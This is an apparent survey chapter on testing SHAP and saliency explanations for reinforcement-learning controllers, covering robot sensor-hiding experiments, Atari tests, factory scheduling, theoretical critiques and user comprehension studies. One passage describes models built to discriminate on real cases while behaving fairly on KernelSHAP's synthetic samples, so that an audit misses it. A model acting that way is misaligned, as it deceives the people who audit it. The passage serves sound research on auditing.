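| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

For Swimmer and LunarLander, the importance figures are a good guide to which sensor's loss would do the most damage. But each task has only eight readings, so one or two of them can largely determine the correlation. In the three tasks in the middle, hiding a higher-ranked reading still tended to do more damage, but there were many exceptions.

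The scores fail the check completely for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Its return is about 3,660 with every reading visible, and hiding any one of the 11 causes almost the same drastic drop, so there is hardly any variation for importance to explain. Engelhardt and colleagues looked at recordings from across the tasks of episodes where hiding a low-ranked reading ruined the return, and saw the robot fall over or enter a state that ends the episode early. A reading may score low because it changes the action only slightly on average, but a slight error at the wrong moment is enough to topple a one-legged robot.

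The Hopper result shows that the scores can't be used to list the sensors the robot can do without, though they may still correctly measure each reading's effect on the action. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such surprises are more likely where a controller can fail suddenly, and that SHAP's poor handling of interactions between readings may contribute. The table only partly fits the first idea, because Walker2d can also fall over, yet its correlation is stronger than that of HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end early.

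They also trained new Hopper controllers, each with one reading fixed at zero from the start. All reached a return of around 3,000 or more except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's rotation speed. A controller can therefore learn to make up for the loss of any one of the other readings, but the original controller had not learned to do so. An engineer who wants a robot to survive a sensor failure could apply this result by hiding readings at random during training.

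Hiding several readings together often severely harmed the controller's performance, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. Engelhardt and colleagues give no figures for this. One likely reason is that some readings duplicate each other, so a controller may work with one of them missing but fail when both are. An operator should therefore not disconnect sensors one after another, starting with the lowest on an importance chart.

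Average returns can also hide a failure. When the Swimmer controller did not receive the angle of the robot's tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, with little in between. The rear rotor has to move to the side opposite the tip. The controller still received the tip's turning speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it does not show which side the tip is on. The robot swam well if the controller happened to move the rotor to the correct side and stopped if it didn't.

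A weakness of the experiment is that replacing a reading with its average can create an impossible combination of readings. KernelSHAP has the same problem because it samples features independently, so its scores could match the experiment's results partly because both methods put the controller in unrealistic states. The test is most convincing when the replacement is a value that a broken sensor would really send.

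Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, applied a more detailed version of this check to a robot arm that uses two cameras, readings of its own position and a written instruction. Its policy learned from demonstrations, not rewards, but the check works the same way. They divided a successful run into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase, and let the robot continue to the end of the task, so that an early mistake could affect later steps. They repeated this for many combinations of phases and inputs and calculated Shapley values for success at the task.

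In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases, which a single bar chart for the whole task would not show. When two inputs could partly replace each other, hiding the earlier one made the later one about 3.3 times as valuable. The same kind of dependence makes it risky to hide several minor readings together.

Kim and Park found that their scores identified the inputs needed for success better than a measure of how much the next action changes. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because they calculated their scores from task success, which the other measure ignores. Still, the finding agrees with the Hopper result that effects on the next action can be a poor guide to the final outcome. Their method is also feasible only in a simulator, because with four phases and four kinds of input, its 128 random orderings would require over 2,000 runs of one task.

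### Changing the world

Hiding a reading tests whether the controller needs it, but people usually want to know why. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the best-known test of such explanations, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps for controllers that play Atari games. They first collected 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps in 11 papers. In 40 of them, the researchers inferred something about what the controller had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

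Most saliency methods blur or recolour pixels, which produces pictures the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a version of the games that lets researchers move objects and change the display rules, then draws a proper picture of the result. They rewrote three claims so that evidence could disprove each one, and tested them on controllers trained with A2C.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the upper rows. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the controller has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did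 not restore the pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the claim that the controller aims at tunnels was too general.

In Amidar, the player has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation was that the controller used the score to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, counted it down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the reward to some degree, usually because the player died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would reduce the reward most.

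The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they come closer, which would explain how the player avoids them. Across 1,000 recorded frames, distance and salience had no consistent relationship. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but when Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation fell to −0.03. Someone who had looked only at the recording of that enemy could have reported that the claim was confirmed.

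They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring, but that any explanation based on them needs a separate experiment to test it. This seems right, and it applies equally to bar charts. The tests do not show that the maps were false, because an observer can draw a false general conclusion from a map that correctly shows which pixels affected the action in one frame. The study covered only two games and one training algorithm, so it cannot establish how often such conclusions are wrong.

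The same test would be easy to run in the simulator for a heated house. Suppose the sun reading has a high score, and an engineer believes the controller shuts the living-room valve ahead of solar heat. The engineer can move a sunny spell from noon to nine in the morning. If the valve doesn't shut earlier, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

Afifi built a small version of this into the routing study. The program searches for the smallest change to a delivery problem, such as a longer time window or a smaller order, that should alter the policy's choice. It estimates the size of the change from the slope, adds a 5% margin, and runs the decision again with the change made. If the choice stays the same, the prediction has failed. A dispatcher could understand the result without knowing what a slope is.

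### Writing down expectations in advance

Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, tried to make explanations testable for a household appliance manufacturer. The controller decides which of eight product types a pre-assembly station makes next, in lots of 50. Four final-assembly stations then take the products from a buffer with limited space. The reward penalises the risk of running out of a product and the effort of switching the pre-assembly station between products.

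From the reward and their knowledge of the factory, Fischer and colleagues derived two hypotheses. Low stock or high demand for a product should make the controller more likely to produce it. Having just produced it should also make the controller more likely to continue, because this avoids a switch. They then compared both hypotheses with the scores for 103 decisions and sorted the outcome into three cases:

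- If the scores agree with the hypotheses, production planners receive the hypotheses as the explanation and never have to read a chart.
- If they agree only in part, the team looks at the factory data again, revises the hypotheses and preferably tests them on new data.
- If they disagree and the hypotheses still seem sound, the team tries another explanation method and then suspects the controller.

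The Deep SHAP scores mostly agreed with both hypotheses. A second method, which multiplies each reading by its slope, supported both hypotheses for two of the four products the controller had made. Its scores for the other two were too small to interpret clearly. In a different week with only two products, the Deep SHAP scores agreed with the hypotheses again, but the second method gave contradictory scores.

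The workflow is clearly better than explaining a chart after seeing it, and planners can contribute to the hypotheses without knowing any machine learning. But these hypotheses could hardly fail. If having just made a product lowered the chance of making it again, the team could attribute this to a shortage of another product. Higher long-term demand for product 1 was associated with making product 8. This looks wrong, but the team suggested that product 8 was probably more urgent. They had also studied the same 103 decisions before writing the hypotheses.

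Scores can also match expectations without being true of the controller. Fischer and colleagues preferred Deep SHAP partly because its scores matched the hypotheses more often, but a method that always produced sensible-looking scores would do better on that test even if the controller were faulty. They acknowledge that they did not measure fidelity, that the scores cannot establish causes, and that they had no precise rule for what counts as a mismatch. They also had to explain a rebuilt copy of the network, which chose differently from the original in five cases.

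A stronger test would be to change the state of the simulated factory. For instance, one could take a state in which the controller is about to switch to product 8, fill the buffer with product 8, and see whether the controller still switches. Either result would be strong evidence about whether the scores are true of the controller.

### Objections to Shapley values as such

Some critics argue that Shapley values are the wrong quantity even when they are calculated perfectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) starts from the choice between independent sampling, which can produce impossible states, and conditional sampling, which needs extra modelling.

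They add that conditional scores depend on how many copies of a reading there are. In the heating example, temperature scored +1.5 kW and occupancy +0.5 kW. If we add a light sensor that is on exactly when someone is home, and count either sensor as revealing occupancy, temperature scores +1.67 kW, while occupancy and lights score +0.17 kW each. The controller is the same, but the combined credit for someone being home has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33 kW.

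Independent sampling also makes it possible to hide a model's behaviour deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates. A supplier could in principle do the same with a sealed controller. Changing the world the controller operates in is the best check against this, because the controller then receives only states that can occur.

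Defenders of these methods have answered some of these objections. Merrick and Taly prefer independent sampling, which gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, and they choose the reference to suit the question. Frye and colleagues count only the orderings in which causes come before their effects, which removes the problem with copies. If the lights only follow occupancy, they get a score of zero and the other scores return to their old values. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much someone knows about the causes. For controllers, Beechey and colleagues state which quantity they explain and what they assume about unknown readings, but readers still have to know these definitions.

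Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of readings that guarantees the output. It shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

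Suppose a controller turns the heating on if the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and each condition holds half the time, independently. Tonight the room is cold and electricity is expensive, so the heating is on. The cold alone guarantees this, so the price is irrelevant in the logical sense. But the price has a Shapley value of −0.125, because an expensive tariff keeps the heating off in warm rooms. That score would mislead a householder who wants to know if waiting for a cheaper tariff would change anything tonight, but it is informative about how the controller treats prices in general. *A Refutation* itself calls for more research on how common such functions are.

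The most damaging result for practical use is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns questions such as "would the output rise if this reading rose a little?" and methods whose scores add up to the total and treat separate effects separately. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Take any rule that turns a score into a yes-or-no answer. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of false cases it rejects, both measured on the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

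$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof works because the score also depends on reference states far from the current one. Someone can give the score any value by changing how the model behaves in those distant states, without changing how it behaves near the current state.

The heat pump already running at its 2.2 kW limit is a mild case. Temperature has a Shapley value of +1.3 kW there, although a colder room would not make the pump use more power.

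The theorem covers the worst case among all sufficiently flexible models, and training doesn't deliberately select that case, so the scores may be more accurate for trained models. For linear models they give the right answer, which may be why de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen could rebuild their aircraft controller's commands from SHAP slopes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. None of these networks was a controller, so we don't know how badly SHAP does on such questions for a heating policy.

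They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. In their experiments, they found the true answer by making 20 copies of an input and varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Doing this for all 34 readings of the Madrid heating policy would take 680 queries, compared with 10,000 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets and five reference states. This would produce curves like those Bezold and colleagues drew for the compressed-air plant, with the same limitation that each curve varies only one reading.

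## Judging who can read the output

A feature score can pass every check for accuracy and still mislead the reader. SHAP software typically gives each input a number and a short label, but the information needed to interpret them is often in the code behind the chart or known only to the person who ran it. Specialists debugging a controller can cope with this because they usually chose the reference data, know what the network outputs, and can repeat the calculation with other settings if a bar looks odd. They also want the detail, because they use the scores as a starting point for further tests. Remman and colleagues considered their own robot-arm plots suited to specialists. A heating engineer or a householder may have only the chart.

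### What it takes to read one bar

Suppose a controller sets the water temperature for underfloor heating. Its average choice over a winter of recorded states is 35 °C, but at 2 p.m. on a bright February day it chooses 33 °C. The SHAP chart for this decision is headed "output 1". One bar, labelled "rad_dir = 0.70", has a score of −3.0, and the other bars add up to +1.0.

Read correctly, the bar means that the sun reading accounts for 3 °C of cooling relative to the winter average, while the other readings together account for 1 °C of warming. To get that far, a reader needs to know six things:

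| What the reader has to know | What a sensible person might think | What is true here |
|---|---|---|
| The reference | The sun made the water 3 °C cooler than yesterday | The comparison is with the average over a whole winter, nights included |
| The units | The room will be 3 °C cooler, or the heating is down by 3% | The score is in degrees of water temperature |
| That the scores add up | The water is 3 °C below average | It is 2 °C below, because the other scores add up to +1.0 |
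| That scores describe the controller and not the world | The sun has warmed the house by 3 °C | The controller responded to a sensor reading, and the house may still be cold |
| Which action is meant | The controller turned the heating down in every room | The chart covers only the water temperature, and each valve has its own scores |
| What the feature name stands for | A radiator is 70% open | "rad_dir" is direct solar radiation, scaled so that 1 is the highest value in the training data |

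These are all reasonable mistakes. "Rad" does mean radiator to a heating engineer, and people usually want to know why today is different from yesterday. But if yesterday was just as sunny, the sun accounts for none of the difference, even though the bar still reads −3.0.

The units are harder to interpret when the output is a choice, such as opening or shutting a valve. The scores may then be in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. A score of +1 raises the probability of opening the valve from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%.

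Someone who knows that the scores add up can still wrongly assume that the water would be 3 °C warmer without the sun. A Shapley value is not the effect of changing one reading, as with occupancy in the earlier heating example.

Treating an explanation of the controller as a fact about the world is probably the most dangerous of the six mistakes. If a faulty sensor reports bright sun on a dark afternoon and the other readings are the same, the bar still shows −3.0. A householder who reads the bar as a fact about the weather may think the chart confirms that the sensor works.

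### Engineers and a grinding machine

In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) showed SHAP-based explanations to people who know an industrial process in which a machine crushes ore between two rollers. A program recommends the pressure and the roller speed, and operators check each recommendation before acting on it. The program is an optimiser, not a reinforcement-learning controller. It uses a physics-based model, with some parameters fitted to data, to get as close as possible to the targets for throughput and fineness. The SHAP scores divide the change in a recommended setting among the changes in the ore and the targets, so reading them requires much the same knowledge as reading scores for a learned controller.

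The language model GPT-5 turned the scores into text, and three domain experts (two process engineers and a specialist in this type of machine) commented on it informally. They found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. The raw SHAP values did not help those unfamiliar with the method, and one reviewer could not follow even the section that explained them, "What These SHAP Values Mean". The experts also preferred rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8, and speeds given as percentages of the maximum.

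Darm and colleagues changed the format in response:

- A one-sentence summary gives the recommendation and the main reason for it.
- The text compares the new operating conditions with the previous ones.
- Sentences give the contributions in bar or per cent, and the raw SHAP values are gone.
- Numbers are rounded.

In their example, the operator wants less throughput and accepts a slightly coarser product, and the incoming ore has also become coarser. The program recommends lowering the pressure from 125 to 122 bar and the speed from 88% to 87% of the maximum. According to the text, the coarser product target lowers the pressure by about 3.5 bar, and the coarser ore raises it by about 0.5 bar. The speed falls because the operator asked for less throughput.

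The new format supplies most of the information missing from a raw chart bar. It compares the recommendation with the previous settings, which is probably the comparison an operator has in mind. It names the setting and the units, and a reader can check that the two contributions add up to −3 bar. However, the text also gives a physical reason for the change, that the machine does not need to crush as hard, which the scores alone do not contain. Giving this reason is fairly safe when the optimiser works from a physical model, but a learned controller might have lowered the pressure for a different reason.

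Informal comments from three people are useful for finding faults in a format, but they cannot show that the revised format works. Darm and colleagues did not test comprehension and report no second round of feedback on the revised text. Their conclusion mentions feedback from plant operators, although the three reviewers were two engineers and a machine specialist. Darm and colleagues plan a formal user study.

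### Liking an explanation and reading it correctly

Three larger studies, which used predictive models rather than controllers, suggest that people can be satisfied with feature scores and confident about them without reading them correctly.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts. The participants used a no-code program to explain a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. They worked with three charts: permutation importance, KernelSHAP scores for one customer, and a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The success rate was 100% for permutation importance and 80% for KernelSHAP.

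These rates are weak evidence of comprehension. Participants succeeded if they displayed the chart and interpreted it aloud, and the published criterion does not require the interpretation to be correct. Everyone had also watched a video on how to read the charts. The paper gives the rates for 20 people, but its task list assigns the separate KernelSHAP task to only half of them, so 80% may mean eight people out of ten.

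Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts did, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of the level of detail. Some participants seem to have misread the charts. The median response to whether the explanations showed how accurate the model was was "strongly agree", but KernelSHAP scores and partial dependence plots contain no information about accuracy. Permutation importance shows how much performance drops when a feature is shuffled, not how good the performance was originally.

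Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that they could predict the system. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show an improvement.

An older study, *Does this Explanation Help?* (Meza Martínez, Nadj and colleagues, 2023), redesigned four kinds of explanation for a model that approves or rejects loans and measured what people learned from them. The four were SHAP; LIME; Anchors, which gives a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's decision; and DICE, which lists changes that would reverse it. In the second of three rounds of redesign, 235 people from a crowdsourcing website each saw one kind. The doctoral dissertation *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Meza Martínez, 2023) gives a longer account.

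The participants studied eight loan applications with the model's decisions and explanations. They then guessed its decisions on eight new applications without explanations. Afterwards they rated their understanding and trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Explanation | Correct guesses out of 8 | Understanding, self-rated | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.31 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
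| DICE | 3.95 | 5.20 | 5.07 |
| LIME | 3.88 | 4.99 | 5.03 |
| SHAP | 3.52 | 5.17 | 5.23 |

Tossing a coin would give an average of 4 correct guesses, and people who did no better than that still rated their understanding at about 5 out of 7. The SHAP group guessed worst and reported the most trust, although the differences in trust and understanding were not statistically significant. For correct guesses, only the difference between Anchors and SHAP was significant. The test also favours Anchors, because a rule can apply directly to new cases, while a SHAP chart explains one decision. Meza Martínez had no group without explanations in this round, so the figures do not show whether SHAP was worse than no explanation.

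Machine-learning training does not prevent this overconfidence. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Each participant worked with either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can be read without a separate explanation method. The models predicted whether people had high incomes.

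The researchers had put faults in the data. For example, they replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with age. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six prepared issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some explained the spike away. Others trusted SHAP because it was popular.

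In the survey, participants had to describe what the chart axes represented. For the score axis of a local explanation, the answers were:

| Description of the axis | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% |

Participants in the last group often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the labels in the data. These figures combine SHAP with the additive model, so they are not an error rate for SHAP alone. Describing an axis in writing is also harder than using a chart.

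About half the survey participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. One participant, who saw a genuine SHAP chart, wrote that the model was right to expect higher incomes from widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. The participant treated a score as a fact about the world and then gave a reason for it.

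### Would training or better graphics help?

Operators could perhaps learn to read SHAP charts, as installers had to learn to read heating curves. The best evidence is *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Kaur's research group. The researchers gave a SHAP tutorial to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, who then explored a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The novices, who had spent about eight minutes on the tutorial, averaged 80.9% on ten multiple-choice questions, and the experts averaged 74.2%. The novices misread the more complex charts at first but improved with practice.

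This is encouraging, but the "novices" were less experienced data scientists, and most participants had graduate degrees. No comparison group answered the questions without the tutorial, so the tutorial's effect is unknown. Participants could also use other methods to answer the questions.

Kaur and colleagues had also provided tutorials, and very few of their participants could explain the score axis. The two results are compatible because a person can identify the highest-ranked feature without knowing what its score means. After the tutorial, one of Naqvi's experts still did not know whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, which was a reasonable question because LIME scores can be slopes but Shapley values are not.

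Training may also fail to teach people how much to trust SHAP. The novices tended to treat SHAP as the ground truth and did not check it against the data. The experts checked more, but several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two of the 12 could tell these problems apart from faults in SHAP. An operator could accept a bad command by trusting the chart too much, or overlook a broken sensor by blaming the chart instead.

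Graphics affect how well people read the output. In Kaur's survey, people who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding. The two groups had different models as well as different charts, but the models were about equally accurate. This suggests that a simpler model may help more than a redesigned SHAP chart.

The loan study shows how hard it is to remove every ambiguity from a chart. The researchers had simplified the labels, limited SHAP and LIME to five features each and standardised the colours for the decisions. Two participants still asked whether LIME's values were percentages. The SHAP chart showed the probability of whichever decision the model had made, so features that favoured approval could be on the right in one chart and on the left in another. Three participants commented on this. The same thing could happen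 with a heating controller if the software switched between charts for "valve open" and "valve shut".

The simplest chart doesn't suit every reader. The project summary *AI Explainability* reports that users in a later laboratory test with 19 people did not necessarily prefer simple explanations. Naqvi and colleagues found that novices liked plain bar charts, while experts considered them too simple and preferred dense plots that let them draw their own conclusions.

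For the bar in the heating example, better labelling would solve much of the problem. The label "Direct sun: water 3 °C cooler than the winter average" gives the reference, the units, the action and the feature's meaning. A line for the total would show that the other readings partly cancel the effect. People are less likely to learn from labels that the score describes the controller and not the weather. A trainer could demonstrate this by feeding a false sun reading into a simulator and showing that the bar changes. An hour of this training seems worthwhile for an operator who sees the charts every day, but not for a householder who looks at one twice a winter.

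### When the wanted information is missing

Readers may struggle to understand a chart, and even a clear one may not contain what they want to know. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems from a study that showed legal experts explanations of a refused loan. The study concerned the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews of about half an hour. All nine saw a global SHAP chart, and eight also saw local SHAP charts for the customer's case.

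The experts found the local charts confusing, and one described them as "too difficult for me". Several recommended plain text. The experts were almost evenly split on whether an average customer could understand the local charts, and they generally thought the global chart was too hard.

Other complaints were about missing information. The global chart contained nothing about the customer's own case, and one expert also wanted to know about the training data and the final percentage that counted as high risk. The experts mostly thought that the local charts did not let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Clearer graphics would not fix this, because a score can show that a model used someone's age but not whether the bank was allowed to.

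The study is small, and the experts answered in the role of a bank's legal adviser. No customers took part, so the experts' views on what an average customer would understand are predictions. The case also concerns a loan rather than a controller.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between engineers and decision-makers. The engineers hand over a ranked list of variables and think they have explained the model. The decision-makers want to know why one variable matters more than another, what a feasible intervention would change, and whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions. This account draws on the literature and practical experience, not an experiment, but an operator would plausibly ask the same questions.

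One way to separate the two problems is to imagine a reader who understands every bar perfectly and see which questions remain. In a heated house they might be these:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why is the water cooler than its winter average? | The SHAP chart, as far as the controller's readings are concerned |
| What would the controller do if I raised the thermostat by 1 °C? | Running the controller with the new setting |
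| Will the bedroom be warm by seven? | A simulation of the house and the controller |
| Is the sun sensor working? | A second sensor or local weather data |
| May the system record when I am at home? | Data-protection rules and the terms of the contract |

The engineers at the grinding machine mostly needed a different format. The text already contained the recommendation they wanted, so moving it to the top and removing the raw scores was enough. A householder who wants to know when the bedroom will be warm needs a different calculation.

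A chart can sometimes be useful to someone who does not understand the scores. One of the legal experts pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they know where to inquire further. Similarly, a chart that lists the readings and their values could help a householder notice that the controller has the wrong thermostat setting for the bedroom, although the list would be enough for this without any scores.

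## Testing whether non-experts can act on explanations of a controller

A householder can read a SHAP chart correctly and still wrongly turn up the thermostat on a sunny morning. To find out whether an explanation changes what people do, researchers have to give them a task with a known right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call an explanation's ability to affect behaviour its *actionability*. They complain that researchers in the field routinely evaluate explanations without involving people, and that those who do involve people mostly ask for their opinions.

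### What to measure

An operator or householder might use an explanation in several ways, and each needs its own test:

| What people have to do | Example in a heated house | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the living-room valve shut at noon? | People may guess correctly from habit |
| Choose the better controller | Which of these two will keep the bedroom warm for less money? | They may judge by the behaviour and ignore the explanation |
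| Find the cause of a failure | Which sensor is sending false readings? | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Decide whether to override | Should you open this valve by hand? | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Rely on the controller as much as it deserves | Do you accept its good commands and reject its bad ones? | It takes many decisions per person |

People's predictions of the next action are the easiest to test, because researchers only have to run the controller. But Gyevnar and Towers point out that a controller may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that someone understands its aim. The explanation also can't mention the action, or it gives away the answer. They suggest also asking people for the controller's goal, or for a change in the state that would make it act differently. A householder could use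 the second kind of answer to work out how far to raise the thermostat before the valve opens.

A trial that measures reliance has to report separately how often people accept right commands and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall accuracy can improve while people catch fewer errors. In an invented example, a controller's commands are right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right commands and 40% of the wrong ones, so they make the correct choice in 76% of cases. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right commands and 70% of the wrong ones. Their choices are now correct in 78% of cases, but they catch only 30% of the wrong commands instead of 60%.

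Satisfaction and stated trust don't measure any of these things. Someone may like a chart that led them to open the wrong valve, and more trust in an unreliable controller is a bad result. Gyevnar and Towers add that such ratings can depend on how researchers word the questions and who answers them. They still consider ratings useful alongside a task, since people are unlikely to consult an explanation they dislike.

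### How a sound trial might work

A heated house would suit a trial of SHAP scores, because researchers can simulate it and introduce faults without leaving anyone cold. The trial could go like this:

1. Ask people about their training in machine learning and their experience with heating systems, and analyse lay users and heating engineers separately.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. The first sees only the controller's commands, the second also sees the sensor readings, and the third sees the readings with their SHAP scores.
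3. Let everyone study the same past decisions, then test them on states they have not seen.
4. Introduce faults with a known remedy in some of the test states, such as a sun sensor stuck at its maximum.
5. Record whether people override each command, and ask for their opinions only afterwards.

The second group matters because a list of readings may be enough to expose a stuck sensor. If the third group beat only the first, the result wouldn't show whether the scores had helped. The group without any explanation matters because it shows whether an explanation helps at all. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered significantly more questions correctly with a new kind of explanation than with an older one, but this comparison can't show whether the older one was better than no explanation.

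If each person made one decision, the trial would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in correct decisions. Having each person make several decisions would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because the same person's answers tend to be similar.

### Describing a controller and predicting its next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) came close to this design in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people through Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, a controller had to attack one of four objects each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

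All four groups saw the game, the controller's moves and the score. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw *reward bars*, and one saw both. The reward bars split the controller's value estimate for each possible attack into six parts, such as the points it expected from destroying enemy forts. The saliency maps showed how much each of those estimates changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by changing its health by 30% or turning it from a friend into an enemy.

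At each of 14 turns, people first predicted the controller's attack and gave their reasons. Then they saw what it did and their group's explanation. The explanation therefore could not give away the answer, and any benefit had to carry over to a new situation. At the end, people described how the controller made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

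Only the group with both saliency maps and reward bars described the controller significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The scoring may have favoured the reward bars somewhat, because participants got credit for saying that the controller maximises its score, and the bars show predicted scores.

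The descriptions also contain some evidence on finding faults. The controller overestimated the harm it would do to its friends, because during training it had sometimes attacked them at random. Only eight people noticed this overestimate, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen the reward bars. That pattern is unlikely to be chance, though Anderson and colleagues picked this idea out of 18 they had coded as one that differed between groups. Of the 15 people who noticed that the controller behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. That could easily be chance, since about half of all participants had seen them.

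The explanations did not reliably help people predict the next attack. The results varied widely from turn to turn, and no group improved over the session:

- At four turns, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At three turns, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.
- At one turn, 77% of all participants were wrong. Most expected the controller to attack a weak tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked something else.
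- At another, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. The controller's own health was decisive there, and Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the saliency maps to see that.

Having too much information seems to have been part of the problem. People who saw both explanations needed more extra time than the maps and the bars added separately, and they ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Some wrote that they were trying to take everything into account, while people without explanations got the same turn right by using a simple rule, such as "the controller attacks the weakest enemy".

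This experiment suggests that a better description of a controller does not guarantee better predictions of its behaviour. A householder might learn from an explanation that the heating controller plans ahead but still be unable to predict what it will do at noon.

### Usability and usefulness

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whether the explanations people find easiest to use also help them most. Its 231 participants, recruited online, saw a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road. The car's rules were the same for everyone, but each person got them in one of four formats: a decision tree, plain text, simplified and indented text, or a short computer program.

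People first watched a one-minute video of the car, then saw four short clips and predicted what it would do next in each. They answered again with the explanation in front of them and rated it afterwards. With the tree, they got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than with the simplified text, after adjusting for their first attempt, yet they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful. They rated the program harder to use than any other format, but did better with it than with the simplified text on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Stated trust did not differ significantly between formats.

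The results varied with participants' experience of computer science. Most had none, and 46 reported at least some. The simplified text compared more favourably with the tree and the program among people with little experience than among people with more. It is unclear from the published figures whether people with little experience predicted better with text or whether the tree only lost some of its advantage. Either way, a test on programmers could lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong format for householders.

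The same rules controlled the car in every introductory video, but it crashed in half of them and reached the finish in the other half. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude to the car but had no detectable effect on their predictions. A satisfaction survey might therefore partly measure whether the house was warm that week.

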